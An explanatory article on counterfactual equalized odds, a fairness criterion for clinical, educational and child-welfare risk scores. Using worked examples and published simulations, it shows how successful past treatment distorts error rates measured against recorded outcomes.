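# Counterfactual Equalized Odds for Risk Scores That Guide Treatment

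## Risk scores, treatment decisions and equalized odds

Counterfactual equalized odds is a fairness criterion for risk scores. Hospitals, courts, schools and child welfare agencies use these scores to estimate how likely a person is to suffer a particular harm, then decide whether to intervene. The criterion requires a score to have the same error rates in every group, for example among men and among women, where an error is a mismatch between the score and what would have happened to the person without intervention. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* as a correction to ordinary equalized odds, which compares the score with the recorded outcome, whether or not the person was treated. The difference matters wherever scores already guide care, as they now do in much of medicine. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical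 Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, cite an estimate that 65% of US hospitals were using tools built on prediction models in 2023.

### How treatment alters the record

Stanford Hospital, for example, relies on the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model that uses 31 clinical measures from a patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Higher scores mean a higher risk that the patient will soon get much worse. Over the course of 2021, four general medical units added an alert to the index. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician both received a message, then met to go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose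 highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it. These groups should be much alike in other respects, so a sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is evidence that the alert and the response to it helped. The researchers estimated that the rate of escalations of care (a transfer to intensive care, a call to the rapid response team, or a cardiac arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients at the threshold (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

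The Stanford estimate is imprecise and comes from one hospital, and the same analysis found no clear change in deaths. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled the randomized trials and found that predictive alerts had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. So the Stanford result does not prove that deterioration scores save lives in general. But suppose it is roughly right for those four units. A patient scores 70, the team acts, and the patient goes home without needing intensive care. The chart now shows a high score followed by a good outcome. An analyst who checks the score against the charts will count this patient as a false alarm, and a new model trained on the same charts will rate such patients as low risk.

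*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for a score that predicts septic shock. Clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the score then appears to have overestimated the risk. According to the paper, the models that trigger the most successful treatment may have the worst measured accuracy.

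The mistake can also lead doctors to withhold treatment that patients need. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted death among patients in hospital with pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat the low-risk patients at home. The model gave low risks to patients with asthma because hospitals had been giving them effective intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that lowered their risk. Van Geloven and colleagues describe such a model's estimates as risks "under current care". A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient instead needs to know the risk without treatment.

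### Two outcomes, of which the record holds one

Statisticians who study the effects of actions usually give each person two *potential outcomes*, one for each possible decision. The notation below follows *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021), and the right-hand column uses the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that Coston and colleagues studied.

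| Symbol | Meaning | Hospital ward | Child welfare hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Group | Sex, race or similar | Race or similar |
| D | Decision (1 = treat) | Team responds to the alert | Agency investigates the call |
| S | Score, or the flag made from it (1 = high risk) | Index at or above 65 | High-risk label on the call |
| Y | Recorded outcome (1 = harm) | Patient deteriorated | New referral within six months |
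| Y⁰ | Outcome without treatment | Would deteriorate with no special response | Would be re-referred with no investigation |
| Y¹ | Outcome with treatment | Would deteriorate despite the response | Would be re-referred despite an investigation |

The decision determines which potential outcome becomes the recorded one:

Y = D·Y¹ + (1 − D)·Y⁰

For a treated person (D = 1) the formula reduces to Y = Y¹, and for an untreated person to Y = Y⁰, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. The patient who scored 70 received treatment and went home well, so Y¹ = 0. The chart doesn't show whether the treatment averted a collapse (Y⁰ = 1) or the patient would have been fine without it (Y⁰ = 0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger database doesn't solve it, because one outcome is missing for every added patient too.

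A simulation by Coston and colleagues shows how much these quantities can differ. They generated 100,000 artificial cases, so the outcomes with and without treatment were both known for every case. Without treatment, 40% of the cases would have come to harm, and with treatment, 4%. A little over half were treated, and the recorded rate of harm, which mixed treated and untreated cases, was 17%.

Y⁰ also depends on which baseline decision counts as "without treatment." For a hotline, the baseline is clear: the agency does not investigate. On a hospital ward, patients would not be left without care, so a sensible baseline is ordinary ward care without the extra response that the alert triggers. Changing the baseline changes Y⁰ and every error rate below.

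### Error rates for one group

In this invented example, a ward has 1,000 female patients, and we assume for now that Y⁰ is known for each of them. Without treatment, 200 would deteriorate and 800 would not. A flag sorts them as follows.

| | Would deteriorate untreated (Y⁰ = 1) | Would not (Y⁰ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (S = 1) | 150 | 80 |
| Not flagged (S = 0) | 50 | 720 |

A *false negative* is a woman who would deteriorate untreated but is not flagged. There are 50 of these among the 200 women who would deteriorate, so the false negative rate is 25%. A *false positive* is a woman who is flagged but would have been fine untreated. There are 80 of these among the 800 women who would have been fine, so the false positive rate is 10%. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table, as the share of women with the same untreated outcome whom the flag labels wrongly.

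Because the columns use Y⁰, these are *counterfactual* error rates. In symbols, for group a:

cFNR(a) = P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

cFPR(a) = P(S = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

The counterfactual false negative rate is the chance that a member of the group is not flagged, given that they would come to harm without treatment. The counterfactual false positive rate is the chance that a member of the group is flagged, given that they would not come to harm without treatment.

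Ordinary error rates use the recorded outcome Y in place of Y⁰. Suppose the team treats every flagged woman and nobody else, and that treatment prevents deterioration in 100 of the 150 flagged women who would otherwise have deteriorated. The charts then show only 100 deteriorations, 50 among flagged women and 50 among the rest, so the ordinary false negative rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The 100 women helped by treatment now count as false positives, along with the 80 flagged women who would not have deteriorated even without it, so the ordinary false positive rate is 180 out of 900, or 20%. Both rates are double their counterfactual values, though the flag and the patients are the same. An analyst with only the charts can calculate the ordinary rates but can't directly calculate the counterfactual ones. Estimating those from past records takes extra assumptions, which a later section covers.

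### The two criteria

Equalized odds compares such rates between groups. The ordinary version comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They required that the prediction be statistically independent of the group once the outcome is known:

S ⊥ A | Y

For a yes-or-no flag and two groups, equalized odds sets two conditions. Among people whose records show harm, the flag must catch the same share in each group. Among people whose records show no harm, it must wrongly flag the same share in each group. The flag may still mark more people in one group than in the other, as long as the difference comes from different rates of recorded harm. Hardt and colleagues liked that a perfect predictor always meets both conditions, which aligns fairness with accuracy, and that a model that works well only for the majority fails.

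They also valued that the test requires only the joint statistics of prediction, group and outcome. An outside auditor can apply it to a proprietary score without knowing how the score works.

Counterfactual equalized odds, which Coston and colleagues introduced four years later, changes one symbol:

S ⊥ A | Y⁰

Suppose the imaginary ward also has 400 men, of whom 120 would deteriorate untreated and 280 would not. To satisfy the criterion, the flag must have the same error rates for the men as for the women. It misses 25% of the women who would deteriorate untreated, so it must miss 30 of the 120 men who would. It selects 10% of the women who would not deteriorate, so it must select 28 of the 280 men who would not. The criterion allows the men's underlying risk (30%) to be higher than the women's (20%). Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) write in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual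 fairness in risk prediction* that a model should find the patients who need treatment and avoid recommending it for those who do not, and should do both equally well in every group.

Satisfying one version of equalized odds does not generally satisfy the other. If treatment works as well for the men on this ward as for the women, the false positive rates calculated from the charts will be 20% for women and 26% for men, even though the flag's counterfactual rates match exactly. The next section explains why. The counterfactual version is also harder to audit. An auditor cannot check it using only the joint statistics of prediction, group and recorded outcome, because Y⁰ is missing for everyone who received treatment.

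The word "counterfactual" here refers to the treatment. The patient's sex, race and medical history stay the same, and we imagine changing only whether the team responded to the alert. A separate family of definitions, covered in a later section, concerns what the prediction would have been had the person belonged to another group. Both Coston and colleagues and Mishler and colleagues distinguish their criterion from those definitions.

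The criterion also guarantees nothing to any individual because, like ordinary equalized odds, it concerns only rates in groups. On the imaginary ward, the men missed by the flag could mostly be the oldest ones, and the flag would still pass as long as the overall miss rate for men was 25%. One response is to use finer groups. Wastvedt and colleagues extend the criterion to groups that combine several characteristics, such as race and sex. They compare the error rates of every pair of groups, then report a summary such as the average or largest gap.

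### From a flag to a full score

So far S has been a flag, and the criterion has reduced to two equalities. A full score, such as an index from 0 to 100, has to meet a much stricter condition. Independence of S and A given Y⁰ requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group among people who would come to harm untreated, and likewise among people who would not. Hardt and colleagues pointed out (for the ordinary version, but the same logic applies here) that if a score meets the criterion, so does every flag made from it by choosing a threshold. Conversely, if the error rates match at every threshold, the distributions must match.

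A ward's alert can meet the criterion at a threshold of 65 and fail it at 50. If the hospital later lowers the threshold from 65 because it has hired more nurses, the earlier finding does not apply to the new flag. Wastvedt and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user, since the right one depends on the application, and suggest repeating the check over a series of thresholds when several may be used.

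A weaker test for full scores compares averages between groups. Coston and colleagues define a generalized counterfactual false positive rate as the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people who would not come to harm if untreated. The matching false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people who would come to harm if untreated. These averages are convenient summaries, but they can be equal even when the scores are distributed very differently. Suppose that all the women who would be fine untreated score 0.40, while half of the men who would be fine untreated score 0.10 and the other half score 0.70. Both groups average 0.40, but an alert at 0.65 would pick out none of these women and half of these men.

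### Tolerances and equal opportunity

Exact equality is a lot to ask even of a flag. Mishler and colleagues note that enforcing it can in some cases degrade a score until it is no longer useful, and they work with a relaxed version. Write the two gaps between groups as

Δ⁺ = cFPR(0) − cFPR(1) and Δ⁻ = cFNR(0) − cFNR(1)

A flag satisfies *approximate* counterfactual equalized odds when |Δ⁺| ≤ ε⁺ and |Δ⁻| ≤ ε⁻, where the designer picks the two tolerances, each between 0 and 1. If the flag on the imaginary ward missed 31% of the men who would deteriorate instead of 25%, the gap of six percentage points would pass with ε⁻ = 0.10 and fail with ε⁻ = 0.05. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these tolerances is right. With two tolerances, a designer can be stricter about the more harmful kind of error, which varies with the setting. On a ward, a patient may die because of a missed case, while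 a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, although staff will start to ignore the alert after enough false alarms.

Setting both tolerances to zero gives the exact criterion. Setting ε⁻ = 0 and ε⁺ = 1 gives *equal opportunity*, which constrains only missed cases, because two false positive rates can never differ by more than 1. The name comes from Hardt and colleagues, who code the outcome differently. They use Y = 1 for the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and require that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in each group. Here Y = 1 is the harm, and a flag can lead to help. The people with the strongest claim to that help are those who would deteriorate without it, so equal opportunity requires that the flag be equally likely to catch them in each group. If the treatment were a burden, such as detention before trial, the same idea would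 protect people who would not have reoffended, which would mean equalizing false positive rates.

### Calibration and demographic parity

Two other criteria often appear alongside equalized odds. *Calibration*, as a fairness criterion, means that within each group, about 30 percent of the people given a risk of 30 percent suffer the harm, and likewise for other risk levels. *Demographic parity* means that the same share of each group is flagged. Calibration has a counterfactual version that counts harm by Y⁰, which Neher and Wolfson use to audit clinical models. Demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, so it needs no such version.

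The imaginary ward fails both of these tests while passing counterfactual equalized odds. Demographic parity fails because the flag picks out 230 of the 1,000 women (23%) and 118 of the 400 men (29.5%). Calibration for a yes-or-no flag requires patients with the same label to have the same risk of deteriorating untreated, whichever group they are in. It fails because about 65% of the flagged women would deteriorate untreated, against 76% of the flagged men. Both mismatches arise because the men on this ward are at higher risk to begin with. A perfect flag would fix calibration, since everyone it picked out would deteriorate untreated, but it would widen the gap in demographic parity by picking out 20% of the women and 30% of the men. As long as the flag does better than chance, a designer can equalize those shares only by making the error rates differ between the groups. Mishler and colleagues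 state the general result that no score can satisfy any two of the three criteria at once, except under highly constrained and unrealistic conditions. This holds for both recorded and untreated outcomes.

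## Why ordinary equalized odds misleads when past treatment worked

On the imaginary ward, the flag had the same counterfactual error rates for women and men, but the false positive rates calculated from the charts were 20% for women and 26% for men. The gap comes from *rescued* patients, who would have come to harm untreated but received treatment and avoided the harm (Y⁰ = 1, D = 1, Y = 0). The team rescued 100 women and 60 men, all of whom appear in the charts as false positives. They make up 11% of the women with good outcomes (100 of 900) and 18% of the men with good outcomes (60 of 340), because a larger share of the men needed treatment.

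Successful past treatment can make an even-handed score look biased, as it does here. It can also hide that a score misses far more of the people who need help in one group than in another.

### A perfect score that fails the ordinary test

Coston and colleagues explain the false alarm with a classroom example. Teachers want to use a model's predictions of who will fail an exam to decide who gets a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose the class has 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without a tutor, and 30 of those 40 boys get one. Suppose also that the model is perfect, so it flags exactly the 80 pupils who would fail without a tutor.

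| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor (all flagged) | 40 | 40 |
| Rescued by a tutor | 30 | 0 |
| Recorded as failing | 10 | 40 |
| Recorded as passing | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged, but recorded as passing | 30 | 0 |
| Ordinary false positive rate | 30/90 = 33% | 0/60 = 0% |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 0/60 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% |

The false negative rate is zero for both sexes under either definition. But by the ordinary test, this flawless model is biased against boys, because it seems to flag a third of the boys who succeeded as likely failures.

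Closing the gap would make the model worse. A designer could do it by also flagging 20 of the 60 girls who would pass anyway. The ordinary false positive rates would then both be 33% and the model would satisfy ordinary equalized odds exactly, but its counterfactual false positive rates would be 33% for girls and 0% for boys. If the school had few tutors, some of those 20 girls would take places from pupils who would otherwise fail. The designer could instead remove the flags from the 30 boys who passed, but those boys needed the tutor, and a model that did not flag such boys next year would miss three quarters of the boys in need.

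In the classroom next door, the sessions take place at lunchtime, when everyone can attend. The teachers assign pupils at random, but the tutor is good only at preparing boys. Suppose they tutor 75 boys and 75 girls, including 30 of the 40 in each group who would otherwise fail. The tutor keeps all 30 of those boys from failing but none of the girls, so every number in the table stays the same. Equal access to treatment isn't enough to make the ordinary rates trustworthy. The treatment must also work equally well in each group, and the teachers don't know whether it does.

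Calibration against recorded outcomes has the same problem. Neher and Wolfson point out that if only one subgroup regularly receives an effective treatment, a well-calibrated score will look miscalibrated for that subgroup.

Still, we can't attribute every gap in recorded error rates to successful treatment. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating on time. According to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, which summarizes an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. Some of those false alarms may have been pupils who graduated on time because a teacher helped them. Nobody can say how many, because the department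 did not systematically collect data on how schools responded to the scores, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports.

The size of the gap allows a rough check of whether rescue explains it. Suppose that "false alarm" means an on-time graduate whom the system had flagged, and that the system's counterfactual false positive rates were the same for Black and white pupils. Suppose also, to favor the rescue explanation, that schools rescued no white pupils and that the system had flagged every rescued Black pupil. Then at least 42% of the Black pupils who graduated on time would have needed help to do so. That is hard to believe of a program that gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores. A University of California, Berkeley, study mentioned in the summary also found that the system had not improved graduation prospects for pupils it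 labeled high risk. Rescue might explain a few points of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### A biased flag that passes

The opposite failure is more dangerous because the recorded error rates give no sign of it. Mishler and colleagues demonstrate it with a simulated school district that assigns tutors to pupils at risk of failing. The minority group makes up 30% of pupils and has the greater need, since 40% of its pupils would fail without tutoring, compared with 20% in the majority. Before the district introduces a score, tutors reach 60% of the minority pupils who need one and 40% of the majority pupils who do. Tutoring never causes a pupil to fail, and its success rate, which the simulation varies from 0 to 1, is the same in both groups.

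The district then adopts a flag that satisfies ordinary equalized odds. In both groups it selects 10% of the pupils recorded as passing and misses 20% of those recorded as failing. For pupils who need a tutor, the relevant measure is the *counterfactual true positive rate*, the share of them whom the flag selects. It equals one minus the counterfactual false negative rate.

To calculate it, split the pupils in need into two sets. Let *o* be the share whom tutors reached and *s* the success rate of tutoring. A share *o* × *s* were rescued, so their records show a pass. The flag selects 10% of pupils with a recorded pass, and Mishler and colleagues assume that it selects rescued pupils at that same rate. The remaining share, 1 − *os*, failed on the record, and the flag catches 80% of them. Altogether:

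Counterfactual true positive rate = 0.8 × (1 − *os*) + 0.1 × *os* = 0.8 − 0.7*os*

| Success rate of past tutoring | Minority pupils in need caught (*o* = 0.6) | Majority pupils in need caught (*o* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

If tutoring is useless, recorded and untreated outcomes are the same, so the flag's counterfactual error rates are also equal across groups. As tutoring gets better, the flag catches fewer of the pupils who need it, with a larger drop in the minority. The ordinary false positive and false negative rates stay at 10% and 20% in both groups. The counterfactual false positive rate also stays at 10% in both, since a pupil who would pass untutored always passes. All of the harm is in missed pupils, and it falls more heavily on the minority because the district had been tutoring more of them.

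Suppose the district now gives tutors to exactly the pupils the flag selects. Tutors used to reach 60% of minority pupils in need. The flag catches 0.8 − 0.42*s* of them, so they are worse off than before if the success rate *s* is above about 0.48 (Mishler and colleagues give the threshold as 0.5). Majority pupils in need are never worse off, because the flag catches at least 52% of them and tutors used to reach only 40%. If tutoring always works, the number of pupils who need a tutor and get one falls from 240 to 152 per 1,000 minority pupils and rises from 80 to 104 per 1,000 majority pupils. The score then takes tutors away from the group with the greater need, but an auditor who checks it for ordinary equalized odds will approve it.

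A real flag might well violate the assumption that it selects rescued pupils no more often than other pupils who passed, because many rescued pupils will have had the poor grades and attendance that raise a risk score. Mishler and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that it would hold, for example, for a high-quality predictor of recorded outcomes. In this simulation, if tutoring always works, the flag would miss more minority pupils in need than tutors did before, even without the assumption. Of 1,000 minority pupils, 840 then pass: the 600 who never needed a tutor and the 240 who were rescued. A recorded false positive rate of 10% allows only 84 flags among them. Even if all 84 went to rescued pupils, the flag would catch 212 of the 400 pupils in need (those 84, plus 128 of the 160 who failed), or 53%, compared with the 60% whom tutors reached. The same limit barely constrains the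 majority, where 88 flags are available for 80 rescued pupils and the flag could catch up to 88% of those in need.

Differences in how well treatment works can cause the same problem even if need and access are equal. Wastvedt and colleagues adapted the tutoring example to four groups. The smallest had the same need as two of the larger groups, and people in need were equally likely to receive treatment, but the researchers varied how often it succeeded in the smallest group. They again fixed the recorded error rates at 10% and 20%. By the formula above, the flag then misses a larger share of people in need in the group that benefits most from treatment. If treatment succeeds for 20% of the people in need in a larger group and 80% in the smallest, the flag misses 28% of those in need in the larger group and 54% in the smallest.

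### When equal recorded rates are enough

Sometimes a flag that satisfies ordinary equalized odds satisfies the counterfactual version too. Theorem 3 in Coston and colleagues gives the exact condition.

In any one group, the people whose records show harm either received treatment and came to harm anyway (D = 1, Y¹ = 1) or went untreated and came to harm (D = 0, Y⁰ = 1). The share of them whom the flag catches is therefore a weighted average of its catch rates among the treated and the untreated. Ordinary equalized odds makes this average the same in every group. Counterfactual equalized odds concerns everyone who would come to harm untreated, including the rescued people, whose records show no harm. Equality in the ordinary rates implies equality in the counterfactual ones only if any difference between groups in the treated part of the average exactly cancels the difference in the untreated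 part. The same must be true of people whose records show no harm. Coston and colleagues call this a balance condition and prove that, once ordinary equalized odds holds, counterfactual equalized odds holds if and only if the balance condition does.

The theorem assumes that some people went untreated in every combination of group, flag and untreated outcome. It does not assume that analysts measured everything that influenced who got treated, because it concerns true population rates, not estimates.

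The balance condition is hard to interpret directly, so Coston and colleagues also give simpler conditions that together guarantee it. The examples above violate all of them.

| Condition | Meaning | An example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Y ⊥ A | Every group has the same rate of recorded harm | In the first classroom, 10 boys and 40 girls fail |
| Y⁰ ⊥ A | Every group would have the same rate of harm without treatment | On the ward, 20% of women and 30% of men would deteriorate |
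| D ⊥ A given S and Y⁰ | People with the same flag and the same untreated outcome are equally likely to get treatment, whatever their group | In the first classroom, only boys get a tutor |
| (Y¹, S, D) ⊥ A | Every group has the same mix of treated outcomes, flags and treatment decisions | In the second classroom, 40 girls but no boys would fail with a tutor |

Real settings rarely meet all four conditions. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that in child welfare and criminal justice, some racial groups are more likely to face intervention at the same level of risk. That breaks the third condition, and any difference between groups in risk under treatment breaks the fourth. The fourth also requires the flag to select the same share of every group, which is demographic parity. But a main reason to choose equalized odds over demographic parity is that groups differ in how much help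 they need, so the four conditions exclude most of the situations where anyone would want to use equalized odds.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the tutoring simulation, the share of pupils in need whom the flag catches depends only on the share rescued, *o* × *s*. Suppose tutors reach 60% of minority pupils in need and succeed with half of them, while they reach 40% of majority pupils in need and succeed with three quarters. Both groups then have 30% rescued, the flag catches 59% of the pupils in need in each, and both versions of equalized odds hold even though the groups differ in their need, their access to tutors and their benefit from tutoring. This match is a coincidence, and a new tutor who was better with one group would end it. Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect such cancellation in practice.

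The two versions also agree if past treatment changed nobody's outcome, because then Y = Y⁰ for everyone. This may be true of some real programs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 records from an Ontario college to test six ways of adjusting scores that predict whether students will succeed. They judged the adjustments by ordinary measures, including equalized odds, and noted that there is only limited evidence that the help such scores trigger keeps students enrolled. If that help does nothing, the ordinary measures are sound, but the college has little reason to flag students. Those measures become less reliable as the help becomes more effective.

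### Correcting a score that was already fair

Because recorded rates can mislead, a correction based on them can make a fair score unfair. Coston and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 100,000 cases, split into two groups of about equal size with the same distribution of untreated risk. Treatment cut that risk by 90% in both groups. The only difference was that members of one group were more likely to get treatment than members of the other at the same level of risk. Overall, 71% of that group received treatment, compared with 40% of the other.

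The researchers fitted a model to predict the untreated outcome, and its counterfactual error rates were equal in the two groups. They then used an existing post-processing method, which changes a model's scores without retraining it, to equalize the recorded error rates. The code came from *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), which had extended equalized odds from yes-or-no flags to full scores.

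That extension uses the *generalized* error rates described earlier, which average the scores instead of counting flags. A false negative rate of 0.50 here means that the people who come to harm have an average score of 0.50, not that half of them go unflagged.

| Generalized rate | Less-treated group, before → after | More-treated group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded false negative rate | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
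| Recorded false positive rate | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

The correction made both recorded error rates equal across the groups, removing a gap of 0.02 in false negatives. But it opened counterfactual gaps of 0.06 in false negatives and 0.04 in false positives, and the less-treated group had the higher rate of both errors. Among people who would come to harm without treatment, the average score fell from 0.50 to 0.42 in the more-treated group and to 0.36 in the less-treated group. If decision makers treat the people with the highest scores, the group that was already short of treatment will get even less.

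Treatment created the small gap that the method removed, so it would have been best to leave the model uncorrected. People at high risk were the most likely to receive treatment, especially in the more-treated group. The members of that group who still came to harm therefore more often had low scores, which made the model look slightly worse for their group than for the other.

Coston and colleagues also tried an older method that reweights the training cases before the model is trained, so that the recorded rate of harm is the same in both groups. This made the groups' rates of harm without treatment unequal, although they had been equal before the reweighting.

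The gap between the groups' error rates after post-processing depends heavily on how well treatment works. When Coston and colleagues reduced the effect of treatment from a 90% cut in risk to a 70% cut, post-processing raised the counterfactual false negative rates from about 0.50 in both groups to 0.64 and 0.65. The score became much worse for both groups, but the gap of 0.01 was no larger than before. When they kept the 90% cut but made the difference in access to treatment smaller, the gap after post-processing was 0.03.

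In a simulation, researchers can make the groups alike in everything except access to treatment. The experiment therefore shows that unequal access alone can cause this harm, even when need and the benefit of treatment are equal. But it doesn't show how often such harm occurs or how large it is in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of treatment and the difference in access. They did not repeat the experiment on the child welfare calls, where the rates of harm and error were already balanced by race. Later simulations don't show how common or large the harm is either, because they reuse much of the earlier ones. Neher and Wolfson kept both the 90% cut in risk and the same tilt in treatment toward one group, and Wastvedt and colleagues built on the tutoring example. For a particular hospital or school, the size of the distortion depends on how many people treatment rescued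 in each group, which can't be determined from recorded outcomes alone.

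## Deciding whether the criterion suits the decision

Where past treatment worked, an auditor should measure a score's errors against Y⁰, the outcome without treatment, rather than Y, the observed outcome. That alone doesn't show that error rates should be equal across groups. Requiring equal rates makes sense only if untreated risk is the right basis for deciding whom to treat and the recorded outcome measures the harm that matters. Even then, a fair score achieves little unless the decisions based on it are also fair.

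### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Coston and colleagues say that a decision maker might aim to treat either the people at highest risk or those who respond best to treatment. The paper's measures are mainly for the first aim. The two aims conflict on a hypothetical ward with two kinds of patient.

| Kind of patient | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Deteriorations prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
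| Frail, with advanced disease | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Treatable infection | 40% | 10% | 30 |

A score that estimates untreated risk puts the frail patients first. If the response team has time for only 100 patients, this order prevents 5 deteriorations, while the opposite order would prevent 30.

Suppose the hospital therefore adopts a flag that selects every patient with an infection and none of the frail ones. The women on the ward include 100 frail patients and 100 with infections, and the men include 50 frail patients and 150 with infections. Without treatment, 120 women and 100 men would deteriorate. The flag selects 40 of those women (33%) and 60 of those men (60%). It fails counterfactual equalized odds badly, although it treats women and men with the same condition alike and sends the team to the patients it can help most. A hospital with this aim should use a different criterion.

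The criterion suits child welfare hotlines better. Mishler and colleagues point out that call screeners must open an investigation whenever a child is in apparent danger, even if the investigation is unlikely to prevent neglect or abuse. Under such a duty, the relevant test is whether the flag catches the same share of endangered children in each group.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that risk scores are the wrong tool, because a high risk without intervention does not show that intervening would help. They propose scores that assign a value to each decision for each pair of outcomes a person could have with and without treatment. A court could then count it as a harm to detain someone who would not have offended if released. The paper sets out the framework but does not build such a score for any real setting. Ranking people by benefit also takes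 more data than ranking them by risk, since analysts must estimate risk with treatment as well as without it.

### Which baseline

In bail hearings, the natural baseline is the judge's decision to release the arrestee without requiring money, whether or not the person then goes free. Imai, Shin and colleagues explain that a person whom the judge releases may stay in jail because of an earlier charge or an immigration case. A person who must post cash bail may also pay it and go home. So Y⁰ for a bail score is what would happen if the judge required no money. An analyst who wants to know what the person would do if free must define the decision differently.

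Changing the baseline can change the verdict on a flag. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 people would miss their court date after an ordinary release, and a flag catches 60 of them. The court then starts sending text reminders to everyone it releases, so the baseline becomes release with a reminder. Reminders bring 40 people back to court in each group. In one group, 20 of those people had the high-risk flag and 20 did not, so the flag now catches 40 of the 60 people who would still miss court (67%). In the other group, 30 had the flag and 10 did not, so it catches 30 of 60 (50%). The flag itself has not changed, but it no longer has equal error rates. Designers should therefore write down the baseline in detail, including the ordinary help that everyone gets, and check the flag again when that help changes. (Treatment that starts during follow-up causes a further problem, covered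 in the section on clinical audits.)

Many decisions also have more than two options. Judges in the Utah trial that Imai, Shin and colleagues analyzed could release an arrestee without bail, set low bail, set high bail, or hold the person without bail. Counterfactual equalized odds is still defined because everyone has one outcome under the baseline, release without bail. But it groups the three harsher options together as "treatment." A flag that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if judges set low bail for high-risk people in one group and held high-risk people in another.

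When a decision has more than two options, one approach is to rank them by severity and classify each person by the mildest option that would prevent the harm. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this for bail in Wisconsin, with three options: no cash bail, a small amount, and a large amount. They assume that a harsher decision never makes the harm more likely, but acknowledge that this could fail if the strain of raising the money led someone to commit a crime or miss court.

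### Whether the record measures the harm that matters

A child welfare agency wants to prevent neglect, but its database contains new referrals. A court wants to prevent crime, but it has records of arrests. A health plan wants to find its sickest members, but it may have only the cost of their care. Each *proxy* depends on more than the harm itself, because a neighbor has to call the hotline, a police officer has to make an arrest, or a patient has to get to a doctor. If neighbors and police watch one group more closely, the proxy will contain more false reports of harm for that group, miss less of the real harm, or both.

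*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) gives a way to write this down. Each person has a target outcome, which is the harm that matters, and a proxy outcome, which is what the record would show. Both have a version for each decision. Under decision t, the proxy makes two kinds of mistake:

α_t = P(proxy shows harm | no real harm)

β_t = P(proxy shows no harm | real harm)

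The proxy's error rates can differ by decision because treatment often changes how closely people are observed. After an investigation, for example, a caseworker may keep visiting the family and notice neglect that would otherwise have gone unreported. Counterfactual equalized odds concerns what would happen without treatment, so only α₀ and β₀ affect it. An analyst who estimates the error rates from treated and untreated cases together may correct for the wrong rates.

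In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 families, 200 would neglect a child if the agency did not investigate. People report families in the second group more readily, including families that have done nothing wrong.

| Families, if the agency does not investigate | Less watched group | More watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Real neglect | 200 | 200 |
| Real neglect, re-referred | 160 | 160 |
| No neglect | 800 | 800 |
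| No neglect, re-referred | 40 | 160 |

A flag catches 75% of the families that would be re-referred and selects 10% of the others, in both groups. It therefore satisfies counterfactual equalized odds exactly, with re-referral as the outcome. Suppose also that among families with the same re-referral outcome, the flag is no more likely to select those with real neglect. Then its false positive rate against real neglect is

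0.75 × α₀ + 0.10 × (1 − α₀) = 0.10 + 0.65α₀

In the less watched group, α₀ is 40/800, or 5%, and the flag selects 13% of the harmless families. In the more watched group, α₀ is 20%, and the flag selects 23% of the harmless families. The flag selects 62% of the families with real neglect in each group, so the entire burden of the biased proxy falls on harmless families in the more watched group. Better methods for estimating Y⁰ would not reveal this, because they would only estimate more accurately who would be re-referred.

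The basic model in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* assumes that the proxy's error rates do not vary with a person's characteristics, to focus on differences between treatments. If those characteristics include group membership, the assumption rules out the bias in this example. However, the paper notes that its methods can be combined with others that let the rates vary.

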